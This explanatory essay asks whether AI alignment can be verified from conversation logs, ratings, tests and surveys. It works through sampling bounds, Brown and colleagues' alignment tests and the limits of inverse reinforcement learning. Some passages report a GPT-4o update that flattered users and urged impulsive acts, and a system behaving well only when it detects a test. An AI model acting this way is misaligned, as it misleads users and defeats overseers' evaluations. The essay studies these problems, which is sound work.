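# Can an AI's alignment with human values be verified from interaction data?

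## What would be verified, and from which records

An AI system is aligned with human values when it follows a stated set of those values across the situations it will meet. Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, hold very large amounts of interaction data, meaning records of how those assistants have behaved, such as conversations, users' ratings, test scores and logs of actions. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can verify from this data that a system is aligned. The question is even harder to answer for long-term human flourishing, because a conversation covers only minutes of a life that goes well or badly over decades.

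A developer might publish the finding that users gave a thumbs-up to nearly all of an assistant's million recorded conversations, and say that the assistant is good for people. If the ratings are genuine and the developer is sincere, what do the records establish?

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar real case. An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, generally did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and finished the rollout on 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The test scores and ratings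 may well have been accurate, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and users who enjoy flattery will rate it well.

### Four claims

"It is good for people" can mean several things, and they need very different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the assistant behaved acceptably in the recorded conversations. User ratings alone cannot verify even this. As Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Lines*, a user may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one that they do not understand. Someone has to read the conversations, or a sample of them, and judge them against a written standard of acceptable behavior.

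A stronger claim is that the assistant will behave acceptably in similar conversations, and ordinary statistics helps a good deal in testing it. If a fraction *p* of all conversations contain a failure, the chance of finding none in *n* random draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So reviewers who checked a million random conversations and found no failures could say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in a million contain one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a chatbot has a hundred million conversations a day, and at that volume there could still be up to about 300 failures daily. The bound applies only to the pool of conversations that was sampled, so it no longer holds once the model is updated or users start to bring it different problems.

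The claim that the assistant pursues the right ends in all cases is stronger still. A system pursues an end, in this sense, if its choices would tend to bring it about across situations, including unrecorded ones, whether or not the system has wishes. Many of the cases that worry people most, such as a system with wide powers that nobody can check, are missing from the recorded conversations. Counting good conversations doesn't show how the system would act in those cases. That would require an explanation of why the conversations were good and a reason to think the same cause will operate elsewhere.

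The last claim is that people's lives go better because of the assistant. It is separate from the claim about the assistant's ends, since an assistant that pursued only approval might happen to leave its users better off, and one with excellent aims might give advice that turns out badly. It comes last because interaction records provide the least direct evidence for it. Verifying it would require knowing how people's lives went over years and how they would have gone without the assistant. The developer in the example has some support for the two weakest claims but has asserted this one.

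### Terms

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions in each situation; "if the light is red, stop" is a fragment of a driver's policy. A reward function assigns a number to states or outcomes, and researchers use it to represent what an agent or a person values: plus 10 for arriving on time, say, and minus 1,000 for hitting a cyclist. With these two notions Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, give alignment an exact form. Let *R* be the human's reward function. Let V*(s) be the most reward that any policy could expect to collect from state *s* onwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less, and let V^π(s) be what the AI's policy π would collect from there. Then π is "ε-value aligned" in a given environment when

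$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Under this definition, an aligned AI never falls short of the best possible score by more than ε, using the human's own scoring. A self-driving car with ε = 0 drives as well as possible, judged by the passenger's priorities, from every point on the map. The phrase "for every state" matters because a log contains only the states that the car happened to visit.

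Verification means establishing a stated claim to a stated level of confidence. For example, one could verify with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in ten thousand gives a wrong drug dose. Reports that users love a system are encouraging evidence, but verification also requires stating the claim they are meant to support. Brown and colleagues build the confidence level into their definition of a test by fixing in advance the largest acceptable chances that a misaligned agent passes and that an aligned one fails.

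A target is what one wants to know about or bring about, and a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for it, as a thermometer reading stands in for health. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company intends its models to behave, says they should give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user" and not only to immediate interests. That flourishing is a target, and the share of conversations with a thumbs-up would be a proxy for it. The document also says that Anthropic wants people to leave conversations feeling better off. This is easier to ask users about, but it is still a feeling at the end of a chat, and it is hard to determine what one would have to measure to capture flourishing itself.

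A hidden quantity is identifiable when no two of its values would produce the same distribution of data. The total on a restaurant bill for two dishes does not identify the price of each, and rereading the bill does not help. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats verifiability as identifiability, so a hypothesis about a system's alignment is verifiable under a given test only if no rival hypothesis predicts the same distribution of results. This standard is stricter than requiring a stated confidence level, because reviewers can verify a failure rate in a given pool of conversations to that level without identifying what the system pursues.

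Black-box evidence comes from inputs and outputs alone, as when an auditor asks an assistant a thousand questions about medication and grades the replies. White-box evidence also uses the inside of the model, for example its internal activity while it composes a reply. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as including the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations, and the freedom to train it further and examine the results. The paper puts training data and documentation under a separate heading, "outside-the-box" access, though a broader use of "white-box" includes the training history.

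An archive of past conversations gives an outsider less than black-box access does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because it lets the auditor put new queries to the system being audited. By that standard, the developer's million conversations fall short, because users chose all the questions and the auditor cannot add new ones.

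### What each kind of record contains

A transcript records what the user and the assistant said, but usually not what the user did afterwards, and often not what the user cared about. Both gaps limited Sharma and colleagues when they searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from about a week of December 2025 for cases in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Privacy restrictions confined them to single conversations, so they could not follow a person over time and mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. They found a severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. They could count actual distortion only where the conversation contained a sign of it, such as regret over a message that the assistant had drafted. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. They regard these figures as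 likely lower bounds, because someone who regrets following bad advice may never return to the chat to say so.

Ratings record whether a user liked an answer at the moment of rating, but most answers are never rated. Nam and colleagues examined the logs of 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks in 2025. Of roughly 36,000 turns, about 200 (0.6%) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 2% of conversations included a rating. At that 2% rate, the imagined developer's million rated conversations would come from a total of about fifty million, and there is little reason to assume that the unrated ones are similar. (Programmers at work may rate less often than people chatting at home, so this total is only a rough guide.) Nam and colleagues got a signal from about 8% of interactions by having a language model judge the tone of the developer's next message. This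 provides more data but still captures only the user's perception. Retention, the share of users who come back, covers everybody, but it is only known later and doesn't show why users left.

Test results differ from the other two kinds of record because the tester chooses the inputs. A tester can put the assistant in situations that rarely arise with users, such as a conversation with a suicidal teenager or a request for help making a weapon, and can repeat them on every new version. Tests don't cover problems the tester didn't think of, as with sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, and they don't show how the system behaves when it isn't being tested.

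AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, also leave action logs that record files opened, commands run and payments sent. These logs are better evidence of what an agent did than a transcript is, because an agent can describe one thing and do another. An entry for the deletion of 400 files is good evidence that the files are gone. Other evidence is needed to show whether the owner wanted them gone, or what followed in another system that keeps no log.

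A contribution record lists what a system produced or helped to produce, such as merged code or completed tasks. It shows that the work exists and, usually, that somebody accepted it. It doesn't show whether the work did anybody good or what would have happened without the system. For example, a programmer might have fixed the same bug herself that afternoon.

Of these records, only follow-up surveys ask about people's lives after the conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Researchers learned this by asking them, and the conversation transcripts would not contain it. Survey results can also differ from ratings. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025)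 had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks, randomly assigning them to versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Averaged over the month, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions about 7 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but the four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The study also included a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation, which allowed a comparison that logs could not provide.

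People drop out of surveys, though, and the results depend on what people say about themselves. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of participants in the four-week trial. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users of a companion-chatbot platform, 1,182 people gave valid answers at the start and 439, about 37%, returned for the second round. Participants also had to have used the platform for more than a month, which excluded anyone who tried it and left within weeks. Researchers can partly offset such weaknesses by linking survey answers to conversation records for the same users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) did this and found that people who said they considered ChatGPT a friend also had a larger share of conversations in which automated classifiers detected affection or a search for support.

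### Two inferences

The developer in the example infers from the thumbs-up that people value answers like this one, and infers from the answer itself that the assistant aims at what people value. The first inference relies on human behaviour and the second on AI behaviour, and either can be wrong even if the other is right.

Sharma and colleagues found that some users repeatedly asked for word-for-word romantic messages and appeared to send them almost unchanged. These users may have valued having their courtship scripted, or they may have been anxious and would have preferred, on reflection, to find their own words. Knowing which was true would tell us about the users, but not why the assistant wrote the scripts. Its training could have left it with a tendency to serve users' considered interests, to comply with any request, or to win approval, and each of these would produce much the same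 scripts.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers values from observed behaviour, in the form of a reward function. For example, it might infer a driver's dislike of tolls from the routes she takes. Brown and colleagues distinguish this from verification, in which a tester checks whether a robot's policy is good enough by the human's reward function and does not need to recover the robot's own reward function exactly. Most people cannot write their values down as a function, so Brown and colleagues suggest that the tester can first infer the human's reward function and then generate the test from it. A mistake in the inferred function would then carry over into the test.

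Researchers may use different rules to infer human values and AI values, even from the same conversations. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined 308,210 Claude conversations that involved subjective judgement and extracted 3,307 distinct values from the assistant's side and 2,483 from the users'. The researchers counted values that the assistant stated or that its choices implied, but to protect users' privacy they counted only the values users stated explicitly. Human values were absent from 54.9% of conversations and AI values from 1.4%, largely because of this difference in method. The paper defines an "AI value" as a consideration that appears to influence a response, judged from patterns in the responses, and makes no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. It adds that conversations alone cannot fully determine the underlying values.

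### The main views

Brown and colleagues hold that a short, well-designed test, like a driving test, can verify alignment under suitable assumptions. Others reply that behaviour alone can't establish which values a system has, since infinitely many reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy. Santos-Grueiro objects that a system may behave well only under test if it has evaluation awareness, meaning that its behaviour depends on cues that distinguish tests from ordinary use. He proves a conditional theorem to that effect. Casper and colleagues want evidence from inside the model and from its development, because they think inputs and outputs alone permit too little scrutiny. Still others argue that no record can count for or against the claim that an assistant promotes flourishing until somebody has defined flourishing, or at least the part of it at issue.

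## How a well-designed test could verify alignment

Brown and colleagues argue that a person could test a robot (their word for any artificial agent under test) the way an examiner tests a learner driver, and they prove it for some settings. The examiner watches the learner do a few manoeuvres in less than an hour, without working out everything she cares about. He then licenses her for roads that neither of them has seen, assuming that someone who can do those manoeuvres will cope with the rest.

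The goal is to find the smallest set of questions that separates ε-aligned robots from all others. A robot is ε-aligned if it never falls more than ε short of the best possible score under the human's reward function. If ε and the permitted rate of false passes are both zero, the test is exact, and no misaligned robot can pass it.

A tester can verify a robot's alignment without recovering its reward function, which makes the job easier. A robot that assigns every outcome twice the reward she does will make all the same choices, so she can pass it without learning about the doubling. She can also prepare one test in advance and use it on every robot, whereas recovering a reward function requires fitting the questions to each robot.

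### The inequality test

Brown and colleagues assume that the human's reward for a state is a weighted sum of that state's features, and that the robot's reward is a weighted sum of the same features with weights of its own:

$$R(s) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(s), \qquad R'(s) = \mathbf{w}'\cdot\phi(s).$$

Here φ(s) lists the features of state *s*, such as a car's speed and its distance from the next car. The weights **w** express how much the human cares about each feature, and **w′** does the same for the robot.

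The value of an action then depends only on how much of each feature will follow from it. Let Φ(s,a) be the expected feature totals if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the human's best policy from then on, with later features counting for somewhat less. To the human, the action is worth **w**·Φ(s,a). So if *a* is a best action in that state and *b* is not,

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)\big) > 0.$$

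This inequality divides the space of possible weights into two "half-spaces" with a flat boundary between them. Only under the weights on one side is *a* better than *b*, as the human judges. A tester who knows her reward function and how the environment works can write down one such inequality for each pairing of a best action with a worse one in each state. Many of these inequalities follow from the others, and she can remove them using linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints.

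To run the test, she replaces her weights with the robot's and checks that every inequality still holds. If they do, her best actions are also better than the alternatives under the robot's reward function, so her best policy is optimal for the robot too. Because the inequalities are strict, no worse action can tie with a best one, so a robot that maximises its own reward will take only actions that she counts as best, in every state. Strictness also excludes a robot whose weights are all zero, which is indifferent between all policies and might do anything. It fails the test because zero is not greater than zero.

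The tester can verify alignment without reading the robot's weights directly. If there are *k* features, she can solve for the weights from the robot's rewards for at most *k* suitable states. She can also show the robot two paths and ask which it prefers. From each answer, she learns which side of one boundary the robot's weights lie on, and with the right pairs of paths, these answers are enough to verify alignment.

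### A worked example

One of Brown and colleagues' examples is a small island on a grid. The tester's reward is +50 for the goal, −1 for each land cell and −50 for each water cell, so she wants the robot to reach the goal quickly and stay dry. Two preference questions are enough to verify the alignment of any rational robot. The first tests whether the robot prefers moving to the goal over visiting more land, and the second tests whether it prefers land to water.

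A simple pair of paths for each question shows the arithmetic. Suppose that each move's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. In the first pair, one path steps onto the goal at once, while the other spends a move on land and reaches the goal a move later. The paths differ by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 of a goal and by one land cell, so the robot passes if

$$0.1\,w_{\text{goal}} - w_{\text{land}} > 0.$$

In the second pair, the paths are equally long and differ in a single cell, which is land in one and water in the other. The robot passes if

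$$w_{\text{land}} - w_{\text{water}} > 0.$$

| | Goal | Land | Water | First inequality | Second inequality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 50 | −1 | −50 | 6 | 49 | |
| Robot A | 10 | −1 | −20 | 2 | 19 | passes |
| Robot B | 50 | 10 | −50 | −5 | 60 | fails |

Robot A gives much less weight to the goal and the water than the tester does, but on a small island it would take the same routes. Robot B looks closer to her because it assigns the goal and the water exactly the rewards she does and ranks the three kinds of cell in the same order. But it gets 10 for every move on land, so walking about for ever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 to it, twice as much as the goal. A tester who compared only the rankings would have passed Robot B, even though it would never finish the journey.

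### From one environment to many

Passing the test verifies alignment only on the island for which the tester worked out the inequalities. On a different map, Robot A could choose differently from her. Suppose the goal lies just beyond one water cell and the dry route crosses thirty land cells. Under the tester's weights, wading is worth −50 + 0.9 × 50 = −5 and walking about −7.5, so she would wade. Under Robot A's weights, wading is worth −11 and walking about −9.2, so it would walk. Her loss is only about 2.5, so from this state Robot A would still count as ε-aligned for an ε of 2.5, but not as exactly aligned.

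Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to establish ε-alignment across an infinite family of environments. The environments in this family share the same states and reward function but may differ in everything else, including which actions are available and where they lead.

The tester first rescales her reward so that the best state scores 1 and the worst 0. In every other state, she lets the robot either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. If she scores a state at 0.6, a gamble with a 60% chance of the best state is worth as much to her as staying. In the first environment, she sets the chance of the best state slightly below her score for each state, at 55% in this case, and checks that the robot always stays. In the second, she sets it slightly above, at 65%, and checks that the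 robot always gambles. A rational robot that passes both checks must score this state between 0.55 and 0.65.

If the robot's scores differ from hers by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, where γ is the discount (0.9 above), she loses at most ε from its behaviour in any environment. With a gap of 0.05, she loses at most 1, on a scale where the best conceivable future is worth 10. The proof establishes less about robots that fail the test, some of which may still be within ε.

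This test always needs two queries, while the number needed by a known method for learning another agent's reward function grows with the logarithm of the number of states. But each query covers the robot's entire policy in an environment, so with a million states, the tester has to know what the robot would do in each of them, in both environments. The robot must also be rational, and the tester must be able to specify the reward for every state and build any environment she likes. A chatbot's states would include every conversation it might have, so nobody could list them, let alone read off its policy.

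### Results in a driving simulator

Brown and colleagues also tried the version of the test in which a program must first infer the human's reward function. The human compares pairs of short car trajectories in a driving simulator. The program estimates her reward function from her answers and keeps the most useful comparisons as test questions. It drops those in which the two trajectories differ by less than ε in estimated value, because a good enough robot might get them wrong.

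The researchers simulated a human whose reward function they chose and hid from the program. In this simulation, the best tests distinguished aligned robots from misaligned ones with 100% accuracy, and one of these tests used just six questions drawn from 100 comparisons. Collecting more than about 50 comparisons improved accuracy very little.

These are good results, but the accuracy figures depend on how the experiment defined alignment. A robot counted as aligned if it agreed with the simulated human on a pool of comparisons drawn from more than 1,000, and the researchers aimed for about half the robots to be aligned. So the experiment shows that six well-chosen questions can replace a very large number of similar ones, but it did not measure how much value each robot would lose on the road.

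In a pilot study with real human preferences, supplied by the researchers themselves, the test was at most 72% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. To label each robot as aligned or misaligned, the researchers looked at one optimal trajectory and judged whether it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores states that a sensible driver seldom reaches. The errors could therefore come from the test, from inconsistent human answers or from the labels, so the 72% figure is weak evidence of how well the method works with people.

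### Why watching actions is not enough

Many systems can't reliably report their preferences, so a tester can only observe what they do. She can put such a system in a state, see which action it takes, and repeat. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of these observations can verify exact alignment, even in a world with finitely many states and actions, unless she makes further assumptions about the system's policy.

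Verification is difficult because a policy may be partly random. A robot that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the wrong turn at a junction has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through a thousand trials there without a mistake. More trials reduce that chance but never bring it to zero. If the tester could read the probability of each action in every state, she could determine for certain whether the policy is aligned in a finite world.

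Short of that, she can accept some risk of a false pass and choose carefully which states to test. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing states in randomly generated grids, none of which fails an aligned robot. Asking for the robot's action along a few informative paths gave nearly perfect accuracy. Asking only in the states behind the essential inequalities took fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. Asking wherever the choice of action greatly affects value took more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward function stayed equally simple, because many questions tested the same thing.

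### What the guarantee assumes

The exact guarantees hold only under assumptions, and without any one of them a misaligned robot could pass.

- The robot is rational, meaning that it always takes the action that scores best by a single reward function. This is why two answers can settle what it will do everywhere on the island. Otherwise it might answer both questions correctly and walk into the sea.
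- The human and the robot care about the same known features. If the tester also minds about birds' nests, and nests are not among the features, then no inequality covers them and a robot that tramples nests will pass. Brown and colleagues call this their biggest assumption. They reply that a neural network can supply very complex features, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person wants and ask for new ones.
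- The tester knows her own reward function. If she has it slightly wrong, she may verify perfect agreement with values that she doesn't hold.
- She knows how actions change the world. She needs this to work out the feature totals, and with a wrong map she will check the wrong inequalities.
- The robot's answers come from the same reward function that will govern its behaviour in use. A system that recognises the test might answer differently there, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even exhaustive testing under one set of conditions could then miss the difference.
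- The robot doesn't change afterwards. Further training can move its weights across a boundary, and the old answers would not reveal it.

Some of these assumptions matter less if the tester is content with an approximate result. The driving tests used estimated rewards and still did well with a simulated human. Rationality is harder to give up, because it lets the tester draw conclusions about questions she didn't ask from the ones she did.

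### Do language models fit the assumptions?

A language model doesn't come with a list of weights over agreed features, so researchers have tried to infer one from its outputs. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) did this for two small models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards outputs that score well on a measure of human preferences. The inferred reward functions distinguished toxic from harmless text with 84% and 89% accuracy. *IR³* (2026) notes that such audits of models after RLHF have been rare.

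Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, come closer to the inequality test. They take pairs of short continuations of the same prompt, one from a baseline model and one from a version trained to be less toxic. A fixed encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The difference in features between two texts then has the same role as the difference between two paths on the island, except that a preference is now only probable:

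$$P(\text{trained model's text preferred}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi\big).$$

Here θ is the list of weights, Δφ the difference in features, α a fixed scale, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. A pair that conflicts with a set of weights makes those weights less plausible but doesn't rule them out. The audit therefore ends with a range of plausible weights, and in the experiments this range narrowed over five rounds of data.

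The narrowing made the inferred reward more useful for training. When Bou and colleagues trained the baseline model on the reward they had inferred after one round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive and broken text. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original classifier.

That is encouraging for a narrow property in models of up to 8 billion parameters, where the researchers knew the right answer because they had chosen the classifier. For helpfulness, which is vaguer, the inferred reward picked the better of two texts only about 73% of the time. The range of weights can also narrow around a wrong answer if the model's behaviour depends on something the encoder leaves out, which would violate the shared-features assumption. The method also infers a reward function, which is the harder of the two tasks Brown and colleagues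 distinguish.

The evidence on rationality is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave 23 models forced choices between pairs from a set of 500 possible outcomes and found that a single utility function (a score for each outcome) explained the choices better as models grew larger. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the task they had chosen. More capable models again had more coherent preferences, with fewer cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But several models also strongly tended to choose an option because of its position in the question. The researchers could correct for this statistically over many trials, but a two-question test would at least have to ask each question with the options in both orders.

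Coherence of this kind may not be enough for a short test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that ranks outcomes consistently should choose a version at least as often when it is made more desirable. When two versions of the same outcome were compared directly, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Against the unrelated statements, an average of only 59.5% of each model's seven-version sequences showed no drop in how often the model chose the outcome as it became more desirable, and the highest figure for any model was 80.1%. This criterion is strict, since one small drop fails a sequence, and most sequences did rise overall. But a short test depends on inferring a model's untested answers from a few tested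 ones. Consistency also didn't improve steadily with model size, unlike in the two studies above, possibly because this measure detects a kind of inconsistency that counting cycles misses.

Even a model with coherent answers may not act on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models and predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for highly ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The models could write better, since work produced after a direct appeal for more effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Many users would want an assistant that works equally hard whatever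 the prize, so this is not bad conduct. But a preference test relies on a model's stated preferences predicting its behaviour, and here they did not predict how well the models wrote. The study measured writing quality, so preferences might still predict other behaviour, such as which action an agent takes.

On this evidence, a driving test for language models can't yet use the rationality assumption, so a tester has to rely on sampling. *Lumos* (2025) describes how to certify a statement such as "the probability of a safe reply to prompts of this kind is at least 0.99". The statistics are the same as for bounding the failure rate in a pool of conversations, except that the tester chooses the distribution of prompts. If she gets 299 safe replies in a row, she can support that statement with 95% confidence without a theory of the model's goals.

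In exchange, she can no longer draw conclusions about other situations, which is what made the driving test attractive. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) offers a related certificate for a "judge", a language model that checks another model's outputs for safety. The certificate bounds the judge's error only while the other model's weights, sampling procedure and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the distribution of users' prompts stay the same.

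## Why behaviour does not fix what an agent values

To draw any conclusion about how a system behaves outside a sample, a tester needs some account of what produces its behaviour, and the natural candidate is the system's values. Developers also need an account of people's values so that an assistant can serve them, and their evidence is mostly a record of what users did.

Both inferences are difficult because different values can produce identical behaviour. Sometimes this is only because values have no natural units. At worst, even a record of what a person would do in every situation is compatible with any values.

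### Many reward functions, one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the easiest case, the observer knows how the environment works, knows the agent's whole policy π, and knows that the agent chooses perfectly. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for a world with finitely many states. A reward function *R* fits the policy if and only if, for every action *a*,

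$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here *R* lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount, and *P*<sub>π</sub> and *P*<sub>a</sub> hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*. The part from the inverse onwards is the value of each state to an agent who follows the policy. The condition holds when switching to another action for one move would never take the agent to a better state on average. Like the inequality test, this is a set of linear inequalities, but here the observer knows the actions and solves for the reward, which gives a whole region of reward functions.

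Some of the ambiguity in that region is trivial. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, as with the robot that doubled every reward, or adding the same amount to each doesn't change any decision. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents. An agent with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) behaves exactly like one with (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). The all-zero reward function failed the earlier inequality test, but it always fits here because these inequalities are not strict.

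Potential shaping is less trivial, because it changes what the agent seems to care about. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as follows. Give each state *s* any number Φ(s), its "potential", and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose a tutoring program works with three states: the student is stuck, has a hint, or has the solution. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 20 for "has a hint" and 0 for the other two states.

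| Step | Original reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck → solution (program gives the answer) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Stuck → hint | 0 | 0.9 × 20 = +18 | 18 |
| Hint → solution (student works it out) | 10 | −20 | −10 |

Under the original reward function, giving a hint is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the 5 for giving the answer. Under the shaped one, it is worth 18 + 0.9 × (−10), which is also 9. Whatever the numbers, the potential of every later state on a route is added once and subtracted once, and the discount makes the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state is left, and that is the same for every route.

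A school would care which reward function the program had. The original function rewards the student's success but not the hint itself, whereas the shaped one rewards the hint and penalizes the success. The logs would still be identical as long as the discount stayed at 0.9. If it fell to 0.4, a hint would be worth 4 under the original function and 14 under the shaped one, so a program with the original function would start giving away answers, while one with the shaped function would go on hinting.

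### What each model of behaviour leaves open

An observer also has to assume something about how values lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what stays ambiguous under the three assumptions that researchers mostly use. One is that the agent always takes a best action. Another, Boltzmann rationality, is that better actions are more likely:

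$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)},$$

where *Q*\*(s,a) is the value of taking action *a* and choosing perfectly afterwards, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. Under the remaining assumption, maximum causal entropy, the agent gives up some reward to keep its choices random.

An agent that always chooses optimally reveals the least about its values. If a woman always orders tea from a menu of tea, coffee and seawater, an observer learns that she likes tea best but not how she ranks the other two. If she sometimes orders coffee and almost never seawater, the observer can infer that she prefers coffee to seawater. Under both of the noisy assumptions, the only remaining ambiguities are potential shaping and one that concerns actions with uncertain results. For example, if someone values a bet on a fair coin at 5, an observer can't tell whether they value heads at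 10 and tails at 0, or the reverse.

This remaining ambiguity does no harm if the observer uses the inferred reward function in the environment where she inferred it. Under the noisy assumptions, the function ranks all policies there correctly, and even under the assumption of perfection it picks out the best ones. It may fail in a different environment. For example, if the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the same bet is worth 9 to one of the two gamblers and 1 to the other. Skalse and Abate prove that if the probabilities of outcomes change at all, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. The same is true if the discount changes at all, provided that actions affect what happens. These are worst cases, and an inferred reward function may transfer well, but the observed behaviour can't guarantee that it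 will.

All this supposes that the observer has chosen the right assumption, but all three are too simple for people. Skalse and Abate show that the assumption of perfect choice is not robust to any error. Under Boltzmann rationality, a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact, and the observer will still find the best policies if the agent takes every action now and then and the best one most often. But under all three assumptions, even a tiny error about the discount or about how actions lead to outcomes can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. This matters because the standard models use a constant discount rate, while much behavioural research suggests that people discount the next hour steeply and later years more gently. (The paper also proves that small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging, but the proof relies on agents who care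 about almost nothing.) The paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of behaviour reduced the error, so the outlook in practice is somewhat better than the theorems suggest.

### Values and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot learn both what a person values and how the person makes decisions from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is the procedure that turns values into action, including any biases and lapses. Together these produce the person's policy, *p*(*R*) = π. For any reward function, some planner yields exactly the observed policy, because a planner can ignore its input and output π. This holds even if the observer knows π completely, so more data would not solve the problem.

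A man might smoke twenty cigarettes a day, say every morning that he wants to quit, and buy nicotine patches that he leaves in a drawer. His words and the patches are part of his behaviour, so any account of him has to cover them as well as the smoking, and at least six accounts do.

| Account | What he values | How he turns values into action | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Health, and relief from craving | Sensibly, until a craving comes | Help him quit |
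| Contented smoker | Cigarettes, and approval for wanting to quit | Sensibly | Find him cheaper cigarettes |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | Does what he does, whatever he values | Anything |
| Greedy planner | Each act he performs, as he performs it | Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | Let him carry on |
| Anti-greedy planner | Not performing each act that he performs | Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | Stop him doing everything he does |
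| Weak will, reversed | Illness, and unrelieved craving | Pursues the opposite of what he values, with the same lapses | Make him ill |

A friend might believe either of the first two rows. The next three are Armstrong and Mindermann's "degenerate" decompositions, (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0), (*p*<sub>g</sub>, *R*<sub>π</sub>) and (−*p*<sub>g</sub>, −*R*<sub>π</sub>). Here *p*<sub>π</sub> always outputs π, *p*<sub>g</sub> is the greedy planner, and *R*<sub>π</sub> gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The last row gives the same behaviour as the original pair (*p*, *R*), whatever that pair is. The negated planner −*p* treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

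An assistant that cannot tell these accounts apart can't play safe either. Regret is the value that someone loses because an agent followed one policy and not the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a result by Everitt and colleagues: for any policy π that the assistant adopts, from any state *s*,

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s).$$

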